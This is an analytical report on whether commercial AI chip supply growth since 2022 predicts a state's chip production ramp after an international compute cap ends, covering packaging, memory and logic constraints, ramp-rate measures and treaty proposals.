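# Whether the commercial growth of AI chip supply predicts a state-directed expansion after a compute cap

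## How AI chips are made and what a ramp rate measures

AI chips are the processors on which companies train and run artificial intelligence models. Private demand for them rose sharply after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and some researchers have since proposed that governments limit this growth by treaty. A compute cap is an international limit on the computing power used to train AI, on the number of AI chips, or on their production. One draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, about a third of the number used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.

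Suppose a compute cap had held for some years and then ended. A government openly wants as many AI chips as its industry can make. It plans the expansion, pays for it and can compel firms to take part. An analyst in another country has to estimate how much computing power that government will have in six months, two years and five years. Nobody has observed a state-directed expansion of this sort, but the analyst does have data on the commercial ramp, meaning the growth in AI chip supply that private demand drove from 2023 to 2025, and its continuation in 2026. How well do those growth rates predict the state-directed expansion?

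How fast a state could make AI chips after leaving a compute cap affects how long other states have to respond. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends that a state leaving such an agreement give four months' notice. This assumes a rival that already has the chips for a training run at the limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest large data centre so far took about four months to build, and the fastest plan for a gigawatt site allows twelve. If the rival must first make the chips, other states have that much more time, which the commercial record might help estimate.

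*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) shows how sensitive the time to respond can be to the growth of computing power. In its worked example, a follower starts six months behind a leader, and both pause. If the follower secretly resumed at once, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position. If it resumed two years into the pause, it would need only 5.7 months, because its stock of chips would have kept growing. The inputs are illustrative, and the assumed growth (a doubling every six months) is faster than the roughly 2.5-fold annual growth in recent sales reported in *AI chips*, a running record of the market by the research group Epoch AI. The example also involves a secret advance during a pause that does not limit growth in chip output. An open expansion would not have the advantage of surprise, but faster growth in the rival's computing power would still leave everyone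 else less time to respond.

### From design to data centre

Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators are a good example of how AI chips are made. The trade outlet I-Connect007 describes the top versions as two large compute dies and eight stacks of memory in one device. A die is a single piece of processed silicon cut from a wafer. The memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies and sits right beside the processor.

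Design comes first and usually takes years, but engineers do it only once per product. A state in a hurry would probably choose a chip it already knows how to make, so the early forecast can leave out design time unless the country's own plants cannot make that chip.

Next, a fabrication plant (a "fab") builds up the circuits on a silicon wafer layer by layer, using lithography machines to print the patterns. The Taiwanese company TSMC does this for roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips. ECIA, a trade association for electronic components, says a manufacturing cycle takes from 12 weeks to more than six months, depending on the complexity of the process. Advanced AI processors are unlikely to be among the fastest to make.

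Testing and cutting the finished wafer then takes one to four weeks, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a guide to the group's estimates of chip components. Next, advanced packaging joins processor dies and HBM into one device. TSMC's version is called CoWoS. Packaging, final assembly and testing together take about eight more weeks.

Meanwhile, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory. They stack the dies and connect them with tiny vertical wires through the silicon. The process takes more than two quarters from the first wafer to final packaging, according to *2024 HBM Supply Bit Growth Estimated to Reach 260%* (2024), a release from the market researcher TrendForce. CoWoS packaging can't begin until the stacks are ready, so a late delivery of memory holds up processors that are otherwise complete.

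By these figures, a country starting with empty production lines would see its first finished chips after roughly six to eight months, assuming working tools and well-tuned processes at every stage. This delay shifts the whole output curve to the right without flattening it.

The last step is installation. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that in May 2025 the cloud company CoreWeave needed about three months to start earning money from delivered hardware, and by the end of that year it needed only weeks. Those times apply when a building with power and cooling is already available.

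### Why the slowest stage sets total output

Every chip needs all of its parts, so a country can finish only as many chips in a month as the production stage with the lowest capacity can support. That stage is called the binding constraint.

This example uses invented figures for a Blackwell-like chip. The logic fabs process 10,000 wafers a month with 60 dies on each, and 70% of the dies work (the yield). At two dies per chip, that is enough for 210,000 chips. The packaging plants have room for 150,000. The memory plants make 800,000 stacks, which at eight per chip is enough for 100,000. Packaging ruins one chip in ten, so the country ends up with 90,000 working chips a month. If the government doubles logic output, it still gets 90,000. If it doubles memory output, it gets 135,000 rather than 180,000, because packaging becomes the limit.

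Epoch AI uses yields of 50–85% for advanced processor dies, with lower yields for larger dies, and 95–99% for the mature form of CoWoS. The newer form that Blackwell needs had lower yields until a design change fixed the problem in late 2024. HBM yields were 20–30% below those of ordinary memory in TrendForce's 2024 figures. A packaging failure is especially wasteful because it also scraps good dies and good memory. A plant that raises its yield ships more chips without adding tools, so part of any early growth rate may come from learning rather than construction.

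Spending more money cannot relieve a binding constraint immediately because of lead time, the wait between ordering a tool, part or plant and receiving it. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, puts the lead time for a new fab at two to four years, sometimes more. Extra lines for the vertical wiring in HBM take less time, with 9 to 12 months for equipment delivery and testing, according to a TrendForce analysis relayed by TechPowerUp.

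The testing in that figure is part of qualification, the testing and tuning that a tool or production line needs before it can make saleable chips. Customers also qualify the parts they buy. The three HBM makers are the most experienced memory firms in the world, but in January 2026 TrendForce (2026) reported that all three had resubmitted samples of the next generation, HBM4, after Nvidia tightened its requirements, and that mass production would start no earlier than the end of March.

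The binding constraint also changes over time. CNAS identifies it as packaging in 2023, most commonly electric power in 2024 and 2025, and logic wafers and memory in 2026. Epoch AI instead names packaging and memory for 2024 and 2025. The answers differ because power limits how many chips companies can run, while packaging and memory limit how many they can buy. Within the chip supply chain, Epoch AI's estimates show the pressure shifting from packaging to memory: four big US chip designers took 99% of CoWoS packaging capacity in early 2025 and 84% by the end of the year, while their share of the HBM market rose from about 66% in 2024 to about 90% in 2025. A commercial growth rate therefore partly reflects which stage was short at the time, and it cannot be applied directly to a country with a different shortage.

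### Four quantities that can grow at different rates

A ramp rate is the factor by which output or capacity grows in a year. It is hard to interpret without knowing which quantity is growing. Monthly capacity is the amount the plants could process in a month if they ran full. Chips shipped counts devices, and computing power shipped weights each device by its performance. Computing power installed is the running total in working data centres.

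The usual unit for the last two is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI's database of the market, divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million. The measure is based on chips' stated specifications, and real performance can differ.

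In this hypothetical example, packaging limits a country's chip production over two successive years. Each packaging wafer yields ten working chips. Packaging capacity is flat in the first year and rises steadily through the second. The first year's chip is as powerful as an H100, and the second year's is twice as powerful. The country starts with 1.2 million H100-equivalents and installs new chips immediately.

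| Quantity | Year 1 | Year 2 | Ramp rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging capacity at year's end (wafers a month) | 10,000 | 20,000 | 2.0 |
| Chips shipped during the year | 1.2 million | 1.8 million | 1.5 |
| Computing power shipped during the year (H100-equivalents) | 1.2 million | 3.6 million | 3.0 |
| Computing power installed at year's end (H100-equivalents) | 2.4 million | 6.0 million | 2.5 |

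The same factories therefore grew by a factor of 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 3, depending on the measure. Chips shipped grew less than capacity because the new lines ran for only part of the year. Computing power shipped grew more than either because the chip improved, and a country stuck with an old design would lose that part of the gain. Growth in the installed total depends heavily on the starting point. If a treaty had removed the original 1.2 million, the last row would go from 1.2 million to 4.8 million, a ramp rate of 4, with no change in the factories. If installation had taken three months, the original ramp rate of 2.5 would be about 2.3.

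Real figures also differ depending on what is measured. Epoch AI estimates that shipments of Google's TPU chips by its partner Broadcom rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, while the total computing power of those shipments doubled. By the end of 2025, chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents in total, but Epoch AI estimates that only around 16 million were operating if installation lagged sales by one quarter, and around 12 million if it lagged by two.

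### Breakout time, and the difference between a burst and sustained growth

Arms controllers have long used breakout time to measure how much warning a rival's factories allow. Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020) defines it as the time a country would need to produce enough fissile material for one nuclear bomb. It depends on the country's machines and existing stockpile. Before the interim nuclear deal of 2013, Iran's breakout time was about two to three months, partly because it held uranium enriched to 20%, and reaching that level takes about 90% of the effort needed for weapons-grade material. The restrictions in the 2015 deal lengthened Iran's breakout time to about 12 months.

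*AI breakout time*, a September 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, applies the idea to an AI pause. It proposes limits, including one on the number of chips anyone may hold, under which a skilled, well-funded team would still need two to three years to get from permitted models to dangerous ones. For chip production, it is more useful to define breakout time more narrowly, as the time from the start of an expansion until the state has installed a specified amount of new computing power. The amount has to be part of the definition because a forecast for ten thousand H100-equivalents is different from a forecast for ten million.

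The nuclear measure is incomplete because one untested bomb has limited military value. Greg Thielmann of the Arms Control Association, in a brief summarised in USIP's *Iran’s Effective Breakout*, therefore proposed also estimating "effective breakout", the time needed to build a credible arsenal. Chip production can likewise have a burst in the first months and growth that lasts for years. For example, a government might have stored dies and memory for 300,000 chips and packaging lines that can handle 50,000 a month. Finished chips would start to appear after about two months and keep coming at that rate for six months. Output would then drop to whatever the memory plants could freshly supply, which might be a fifth as much. Extrapolating from the burst would greatly overestimate the second year's output, while looking only at the memory plants would miss the 300,000 chips made from stored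 parts.

The initial burst of production depends on existing stock and how quickly packaging can start, while growth over several years depends on lead times, qualification and new plants. The commercial record is mostly evidence about multi-year growth.

### Six differences from the commercial ramp

- The commercial ramp began with the world's chip plants in operation, whereas a state-directed expansion begins with its starting capacity: the working plants, tools, suppliers and staff that remain when the cap ends.
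- A government that expects the cap to end can order tools early, store them and put up empty plants, while chipmakers in 2023 had not prepared for the demand that followed ChatGPT.
- It can also stockpile memory, dies and materials during the cap, for use as soon as production becomes legal.
- Private chipmakers expanded cautiously for fear that demand would collapse, and a state can pay for plants that may never earn a profit and compel firms to build them.
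- The commercial ramp drew on specialised suppliers in many countries, and a state acting alone may have to make do with its own.
- Commercial producers never stopped working, whereas a long halt can lead to organisational forgetting, the loss of production skill when output stops or staff leave, including tacit knowledge that written instructions do not capture.

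## How fast AI chip supply grew after 2022, and under what conditions

Epoch AI has published two estimates of how fast the commercial supply of AI chips has grown. In January 2026 it estimated that supply had grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. In October 2026 it estimated that supply had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, after roughly sixfold growth in 2023. The difference is large enough to change a forecast, because over five years the first rate compounds to a factor of about 390 and the second to about 98.

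Both rates describe the computing power of the chips sold in each quarter, measured in H100-equivalents, and differ mainly in the period they cover. The January trend line starts in early 2022, so it averages a flat year, a surge and a slower stretch. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 71,000 H100-equivalents in the second quarter of 2022, 77,000 in the fourth, and 450,000 in the last quarter of 2023. The growth rate therefore depends heavily on the starting quarter. Up to the third quarter of 2025, Nvidia's sales grew by a factor of 2.9 a year measured from the second quarter of 2022, but 3.5 a year measured from the fourth.

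The January data also cover only Nvidia and Google until the end of 2023, when AMD, Amazon and Huawei are added. Epoch AI treats the omission as minor, at less than 10% of production, but in its own table these three companies supply about a quarter of the computing power sold in early 2024. Adding them partway through probably raises the estimated growth rate a little. The October rate avoids this problem by starting in 2024.

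Growth rates for the installed total differ from those for other measures. In an older analysis, Epoch AI estimated that the combined computing power of all existing Nvidia chips had grown by a factor of about 2.3 a year since 2019, a period that includes several years before ChatGPT.

These figures are all estimates rather than direct counts. Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing products, which rose from $11.3 billion in the fiscal year ending January 2023 to $38.9 billion and then $102.3 billion in the next two. Epoch AI divides such revenue by estimated prices to estimate the number of chips. One good check on the result comes from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who disclosed that by October 2025 the company had shipped, excluding China, 4 million chips of the Hopper generation (the H100 and its relatives) and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation. Epoch AI's model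 gives 4.3 million and 2.5 million. An error of that size hardly affects a growth rate measured over three years, though it can distort a comparison between two quarters.

For an industry already expanding as fast as it can, the 2.5 figure is the better guide, because unusual conditions contributed to the 2023 surge. Nvidia launched the H100, which counts as about three of its predecessor, the A100. Nvidia was also recovering from a slump. According to the January estimates, its quarterly sales fell from 226,000 chips in spring 2022 to 152,000 in early 2023, so some of the later growth only restored earlier output. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant, and Epoch AI notes that buyers may have been in transition between chip generations. Nvidia had booked no sales of its next chip, Rubin, by the end of July 2026.

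### Packaging capacity at TSMC

Sales figures depend on what customers order and which designs they choose, as well as on how much factories can produce. Estimates of TSMC's CoWoS capacity measure factory capacity more directly, but TSMC does not publish that capacity in wafers.

TSMC has made looser statements about capacity. In September 2024 its vice-president for packaging, Jun He, said that capacity would grow by more than 50% a year from 2022 to 2026, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Plans Rapid CoWoS Expansion Through 2026 in Response to Client Demand* (2024). A month later TSMC told investors that capacity would double in both 2024 and 2025 and still fall short of demand, as TrendForce's *TSMC's CoWoS Capacity Doubles for Two Years, Still Insufficient* (2024) reports. In July 2026 its chairman, C.C. Wei, still called capacity "extremely tight", according to Wang's *TSMC's CoWoS capacity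 remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (2026).

Every figure given in wafers comes from suppliers or analysts. The series Epoch AI uses comes largely from industry estimates that Nenni posted on the chip industry forum SemiWiki around the end of 2024, in *CoWoS Capacity Set to Skyrocket by 2026*. The numbers for 2025 and 2026 were then forecasts.

The 2025 forecast was about right. Equipment makers told the Taiwanese trade paper DigiTimes that capacity reached 70,000 wafers a month in 2025, according to a Chinese summary of the report, 东方财富网's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026). That is in the middle of Nenni's range but below the 80,000 that suppliers had predicted in October 2024. The 2026 forecast was too low. The same equipment makers said TSMC had planned for 110,000 by the end of 2026 and would now pass 130,000. The brokerage Mizuho Securities has raised its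 2026 estimate from 120,000 to 140,000, according to TechNews' *對手看不到車尾燈！外資瑞穗證券上修台積電先進製程與先進封裝產能* (2026). The reported target for 2027 is at least 200,000, though Chen (2026) describes this as market chatter in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*.

| Year | Nenni's figures (wafers a month) | Latest supply-chain reports | Ramp rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | | |
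| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 30,000-odd | 2.6 |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 (forecast) | 70,000 | 1.9 |
| 2026 | 90,000–110,000 (forecast) | 130,000–140,000 (expected) | 1.9 |
| 2027 | | at least 200,000 (target) | 1.5 |

The ramp rates use the midpoints of Nenni's ranges for 2023 and 2024, then 70,000, 130,000 and 200,000. The rate for 2024 is the least certain, because the ranges allow growth by a factor of anywhere from 2.2 to 3.1, while TSMC spoke only of doubling. The analysts may have set the 2023 base too low, or TSMC may have compared different dates. Either way, capacity seems to have grown about ninefold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2026, much faster than the 50% a year that Jun He gave as a minimum.

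### More chips and better chips

Packaging capacity grew 1.9 times in 2025, while Epoch AI estimates that newly installed computing power was 2.7 times that of 2024. Better chips explain much of the gap, but how much depends on whether one counts chips or the compute dies inside them. A Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5 H100s, but it contains two compute dies where an H100 has one, so each Blackwell die is worth only about 1.26 H100s. Most of Blackwell's gain over the H100 therefore comes from additional silicon, which a factory has to make.

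The next table breaks down Nvidia's growth using Epoch AI's January estimates. Each row shows growth factors from the third quarter of one year to the third quarter of the next.

| Period | Packaged chips sold | Dies sold | Computing power per die | Computing power sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 to 2023 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 4.6 |
| 2023 to 2024 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| 2024 to 2025 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 2.9 |
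| Yearly average | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 3.2 |

In the first year the H100 replaced the A100, and better chip design added more computing power than higher volume did. Nvidia had no new generation of chips to sell in the second year, and computing power per die fell because the company was selling more H20s, a version it had weakened to comply with US export rules on China. Blackwell arrived in the third year, when the number of dies nearly doubled but the number of packaged chips barely changed. (If Epoch AI undercounts Blackwell, as Huang's disclosure suggests, the number of packages rose by perhaps 10%.) Google gained even more from design that year. The number of TPUs it sold rose by 40%, and their total computing power more than quadrupled.

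A state that reopens its plants and builds the same chip it built before the cap can increase its output of computing power only by making more dies. Over the three years in the table, Nvidia's output of dies grew 8.7-fold, but the computing power it sold grew 32-fold because newer chips were more powerful. A producer that had matched Nvidia die for die while still making A100s would have increased its computing power only 8.7-fold. The closest example in the record is the second year, when Nvidia expanded without a new generation and the computing power it sold grew 2.4-fold, though packaging capacity was growing unusually fast at the time.

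Such a state could still switch to a newer design later if its engineers had one ready and its plants could make it. Each switch would bring a one-time improvement, and the state would have to qualify its production lines again.

### A 2025 forecast and what happened

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, April 2025), a supplement to the scenario AI 2027, used the same split, which makes it a useful test. It predicted that the world's AI computing power would grow by a factor of about 2.25 a year until the end of 2027, based on yearly factors of 1.65 for chip production and 1.35 for chip efficiency.

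The efficiency factor measures performance per unit of silicon area, so a chip does not score higher just for being larger. Dean expected Nvidia's Rubin to perform six times as many operations per second as the H100 on about 2.4 times the area. Performance per unit of area would therefore grow 2.5 times over three years, or 1.35 times a year, in line with the historical trend.

For production, Dean considered wafers, packaging and HBM separately and treated packaging and HBM as the limits. He expected the raw capacity of each to double every year. He then divided that growth factor by 1.2, because new chip generations need taller memory stacks and harder packaging, and got growth of about 1.65x a year.

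AI chip production in 2025 exceeded the forecast, which was for growth from 5 million H100-equivalents in 2024 to 11 million. Epoch AI's January table adds up to 5.3 million for 2024 and 9.7 million for the first nine months of 2025. Growth of 2.7 times over the year implies about 14 million for all of 2025.

Dean's efficiency factor of 1.35 was reasonably accurate. Nvidia's computing power per die rose by a factor of 1.6 between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025, partly because it sold fewer weakened H20s. Excluding the H20, the factor was about 1.25. Dean underestimated the growth in production, as Nvidia's output of dies grew by a factor of 1.8 with the H20 included and 2.4 without it. His figures for raw capacity were close, since packaging grew by a factor of about 1.9 and the HBM market rose from about $18 billion to $35 billion, so his mistake, at least for 2025, seems to have been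 the deduction for difficulty.

A state making an old design would lose Dean's yearly factor of 1.35 for chip efficiency, but it would also avoid most of the extra difficulty behind that deduction, since its engineers would not be introducing taller stacks or new packaging. By Dean's estimate, its production could then grow by a factor of up to 2.0 a year, compared with 2.25 for an industry that keeps changing its chips. This favourable case assumes that plants and suppliers can double their capacity every year. If production grew by a factor of only 1.65 a year, output after five years would be 12 times the starting level, compared with about 55 times if chip efficiency improved as well.

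### Conditions behind the record

Growth at this speed depended on circumstances that a state leaving a compute cap might not have.

AI chip output could multiply without new fabs built for the purpose, because the plants for the hardest step were already running and AI chips used little of their capacity. TSMC's most advanced production lines in these years were those it calls 5-nanometre and 3-nanometre. Dean estimated that AI chips took at most 3% of their output in 2023, when, according to some reports, the lines were running as low as 70% full. By 2025 the four largest US designers still used only about 12% of the world's advanced logic wafers, by Epoch AI's estimate, although they took most of the packaging and HBM. TSMC was also expanding the lines anyway. Epoch AI estimates from the company's revenue that their combined output rose from about 420,000 wafers in the first quarter of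 2024 to about 980,000 in the last quarter of 2025. Most of those wafers went into phones, computers and networking equipment.

AI companies could also take capacity away from other products. They got more logic wafers by outbidding phone makers for production slots, as CNAS describes, and did much the same in memory. This leaves much less memory for other buyers, because a gigabyte of HBM uses three to four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. Diversion can continue only while other products still use some of the capacity, and AI already accounts for the majority of demand for DRAM, the type of memory from which HBM is made. A government could order the same diversion on the first day of an expansion, provided its country has modern phone-chip and memory plants.

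Packaging, the early bottleneck, was a small business in 2023, so TSMC could double its packaging capacity by adding about 15,000 wafers a month. According to Nenni's post, TSMC was preparing a plant in Tainan with floor space for 40,000 to 50,000 wafers a month, about three times its total CoWoS capacity a year earlier, though it planned to use part of the space for other kinds of packaging. Packaging plants are also quicker to build than fabs. Jun He said TSMC could build a packaging plant in two years or less, down from three to five. Tools take at least seven to nine months to arrive, according to Chen.

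The supply chain crossed borders at every stage. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, TSMC makes the dies in Taiwan on lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, and most of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes from South Korea. China, however, lost access to part of this chain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, just before new US export controls closed that market. US designers then bought almost all the world's HBM, so their growth in 2025 came partly from China's loss of supply. Huawei made only about 3% of the computing power sold in the third quarter of that year. The worldwide growth rate mainly reflects companies with access to the whole chain, and may be a poor guide to how fast a country could expand supply on its own.

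Finally, buyers could pay for the expansion. The four US designers' spending on logic, memory, packaging and other chip components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and some customers have reportedly offered to finance new production lines at SK Hynix. But in June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* showed the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Growth at the same pace would then require borrowing or other outside money.

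### How the binding constraint moved

The packaging shortage of 2023 lasted into early 2025. It eased as TSMC opened new CoWoS lines, but a memory shortage followed, partly because newer chips use more memory. Nvidia's B300, a later Blackwell chip, has 288 gigabytes of HBM, against 141 for the H200 of 2024. Memory accounted for about $20 billion of the $30 billion increase in component spending in 2025, and by the end of that year it made up about two-thirds of the component cost of an AI chip.

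The shortage of electric power in 2024 and 2025 affected chip supply indirectly. A company that expects to run short of power orders fewer chips, as CNAS points out, and chipmakers then have less reason to expand. Power shortages that held down earlier orders may have caused part of the 2026 chip shortage, along with chipmakers' own caution about investing.

By 2026 logic wafers were scarce as well. This was the clearest error in Dean's forecast, which called wafers "very unlikely" to be a bottleneck before 2028. Dean expected AI chips to need no more than about 40% of TSMC's advanced capacity by 2027, and thought that left enough room. But demand was concentrated on one part of that capacity, the 3-nanometre lines. The newest AI chips, including Nvidia's Rubin and Google's TPUv7, all use those lines, and so do phone chips. The lines were about 70% full in early 2025. By the end of that year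 they were at or above their planned limit, and TSMC was putting off maintenance to increase output.

Packaging was also in short supply again in 2026. In May, CNAS quoted the research firm SemiAnalysis describing CoWoS packaging as "tight but easing", but noted that a reported shortage had led analysts to cut their forecast of Google's 2026 production from four million chips to three million. In September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported simultaneous shortages of 3-nanometre wafers, 2-nanometre wafers and packaging.

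The order of these shortages probably made early growth faster. Packaging, which was short in 2023, was the stage TSMC could expand most quickly. New memory and logic fabs take longer to build, and the industry needed them only after it had used up spare capacity and taken over lines from other products. A country that runs short of logic wafers first would face this slower expansion from the start.

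### Why a growth factor needs a starting capacity

Suppose three countries each increase their chip output by 2.5 times a year, the recent commercial rate, and each wants to make a million H100-equivalents a quarter. A country that starts at 400,000 a quarter gets there in one year, one that starts at 100,000 takes two and a half years, and one that starts at 10,000 takes five. A rival that has to respond therefore learns much more from a country's starting output than from its growth rate.

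The growth rate also depends on a country's starting capacity, because companies build plants in units of a certain size. A new packaging plant that can process 45,000 wafers a month would raise capacity by a factor of 10 in a country that had 5,000, but by a factor of only 1.6 in a country that had 70,000. Similarly, TSMC's CoWoS capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in 2024 and should grow by a factor of 1.9 in 2026, even though TSMC added about 23,000 wafers a month in 2024 and is adding about 60,000 in 2026.

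A very high growth rate after a cap could therefore mean only that the cap had left almost no production capacity. It would be a mistake to apply the sixfold growth of 2023 to a country with large idle plants, or to assume that a country with one small pilot line cannot exceed 2.5-fold growth. For the first year or two, it makes more sense to count the wafers, memory stacks and packages that the surviving plants can process each month, then add the capacity of each new plant from the date it would open.

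## What production capacity different compute caps would leave standing

How many wafers, memory stacks and packages a country can process when a cap ends depends largely on what the cap prohibited. A treaty that limits only training runs could leave every chip plant running, while a ban on AI chips could leave the same plants making phone processors or standing empty. Three published proposals differ widely in what they would prohibit.

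### What three proposals would do to chip production

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would ban training runs above 10^24 operations but let AI chip production continue. Inspectors would follow every new chip from the fabrication of its logic and memory dies to its installation in a registered data centre, and any plant they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. An executive council, at first only the United States and China, could also limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. The limit would leave room to replace ageing chips and add some for approved uses, but not to build up spare capacity for a breakout. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, included the inspections but no production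 limit.

MIRI's proposal would control equipment more tightly than chips. Members could normally expect permission to sell each other AI chips, but transferring the machines that make them would require the council's unanimous agreement. These machines can make chips for many years, whereas a chip is useful for only a few, and MIRI worries that a country might join, build up a supply chain and then leave. The rule has a gap because members could freely trade equipment for making other advanced chips, and the same lithography machines print both phone chips and AI chips. An annex that nobody has written would determine whether a new machine at a phone-chip plant counts as AI equipment.

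Under the MIRI draft, a member that gives notice to leave would have to hand over its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment, or make them permanently unusable. A government that wants to expand chip production is unlikely to do this willingly. MIRI's commentary notes that North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted sanctions rather than give up its weapons programme. The draft would allow the remaining members to disable AI hardware by force as a last resort, so the departing state's starting capacity could depend on whether they were willing to do so.

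The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, published Plan A in July 2026 as part of *AI 2040*, and calls it a recommendation rather than a prediction. Under the plan, the United States and China would take joint control of the chip supply, hold back improvements in AI software from about 2030, and keep adding computing power. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the plan, explains that chip plants would keep working but could sell only to licensed customers, with auditors from both countries on site. The two countries would also locate an estimated 98.5% of existing chips and move them to data centres that both can inspect.

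Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates that production under this plan would raise total computing power about 100-fold by 2033 and a further 100-fold by 2040. That is growth of about fivefold a year until 2033 and between 1.3-fold and twofold a year after that. The fivefold rate is well above both of Epoch AI's estimates for commercial growth (2.5-fold and 3.3-fold), and it assumes an economy in which AI systems and robots do much of the work. To deter cheating, the United States and China would each keep their data centres, chip plants and robots where the other could easily destroy them. For example, American data centres would be in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada.

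In April 2026 the AI researcher David Krueger proposed dismantling the supply chain instead. Governments would get rid of advanced AI chips and close the plants that make them, above all TSMC's. They could compensate the companies and pay generously for chips people handed in. They might also need to watch former chip engineers to make sure nobody secretly restarted the industry. Krueger thinks consumers would lose little apart from AI, because phones and laptops have barely improved in recent years.

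### Three starting states

Under these rules, a state-directed expansion would start with chip plants in one of three states. In the running state, plants still make AI chips. In the converted state, the cap has stopped AI chip production, but the plants have stayed busy making phone, PC and server chips. In the dismantled state, the plants have closed or lost their equipment.

| Starting state | What the country lacks on the first day | Wait for the first new AI chips |
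|---|---|---|
| Running | Possibly nothing | None |
| Converted | AI masks, and perhaps equipment for memory stacking and packaging | 6–10 months, or more than a year without the stacking equipment |
| Dismantled | Working plants, and perhaps the firms that supplied them | Several years, or more than a decade |

If governments dismantled production capacity, the time needed to rebuild it would depend on how much they dismantled. CNAS's estimate of two to four years to build a new fab assumes that toolmakers are still in business. If governments had decommissioned all existing chips and the whole supply chain, MIRI estimates that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild its AI infrastructure. Plants that closed with their tools in place could restart sooner, though they would have lost some of their skilled staff.

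The same treaty can produce different starting states, depending on how it ends. The MIRI draft leaves the running state if a member withdraws with its plants intact, and the dismantled state if the member surrenders its equipment first. If inspectors cannot track new chips reliably, MIRI's fallback is to ban all production of AI chips and check that plants make only other kinds, which would leave the converted state. Plan A leads to the running state unless the other side carries out its threat to destroy the plants.

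The running state also covers a wide range of output. Suppose a country has 10 million H100-equivalents, each chip lasts five years, and the treaty allows only replacements. Its plants would then make 2 million H100-equivalents a year. Under Plan A, the stock of computing power would be growing about fivefold a year in the early 2030s, so four-fifths of the chips in use at the end of a year would be less than a year old. At that growth rate, a country with the same 10 million would be making about 8 million a year.

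A production limit would also convert part of the industry to other products. If plants that could make 14 million H100-equivalents a year (about the world total for 2025) were limited to 3 million, their owners would switch the spare logic and memory lines where they could, but much of the packaging equipment would sit idle.

Chipmakers could convert AI production lines only as far as there was demand for ordinary chips. A ban would free all the DRAM lines that had been making HBM, and some would probably close if phone, PC and server makers did not need that much extra memory. Logic lines could face the same problem if the ban came late. The *Compute Forecast* of the Europe 2031 project assumes that by 2031 half the world's capacity in extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the technique for printing the most advanced chips, goes into AI chips. Other customers would find that harder to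 absorb than the 12% of advanced logic wafers that the four largest US designers used in 2025.

### Switching an ordinary plant back to AI chips

Logic fabrication is the easiest stage to switch between AI chips and other processors. Most AI chips up to 2025 were made on versions of TSMC's 5-nanometre process, which also makes phone and PC processors, so the main machines can stay in place. No country has converted a whole industry and then converted it back, and the times below for masks and fabrication are rough assumptions.

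The plant first needs masks, the plates that carry the pattern for each layer of the chip. An advanced chip requires several dozen. If the country stored its old AI masks, engineers only have to clean and inspect them. If it has only the design files, a new set might take two or three months to make.

Engineers then adjust the process. A phone chip has to save battery power, while an AI chip carries large currents across a much bigger die, so the two use different mixes of transistors and different upper layers of wiring. Server processors are closer to AI chips, so a plant that has been making them should need less retuning. A commercial manufacturer would normally run test wafers before starting full production. A government in a hurry could order both at once and risk having to scrap some wafers.

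Wafers then take perhaps four months to pass through the plant, near the lower end of ECIA's range. Meanwhile, the phone wafers already on the line keep coming out, so the switch would not affect phone makers for months. Testing, cutting and packaging add two to three months. The first AI chips would therefore appear after six or seven months with stored masks, or eight to ten with new ones, if memory and packaging are ready by then.

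Memory production is harder to switch. An HBM die comes from the same type of plant as ordinary DRAM, but it has a different design and needs its own masks. The plant must also etch vertical channels through each die, fill them with metal, and bond eight or more thinned dies into a stack. Ordinary phone and PC memory does not need these channels, so a company under a long ban would have little commercial reason to keep the equipment for them. If it kept the equipment, HBM would take a little over two quarters by TrendForce's figures, plus any time for masks, and would be ready at about the same time as the processors. Otherwise the country would have to wait another 9 to 12 months for new equipment. It could process memory wafers in the meantime, but its first finished chips would still take more than a year.

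Packaging is also specialised. Most phone and PC chips do not need CoWoS, but some server processors use similar methods and might keep a few lines running. Chen reported that new packaging tools take at least seven to nine months to arrive.

### From wafers to AI processors

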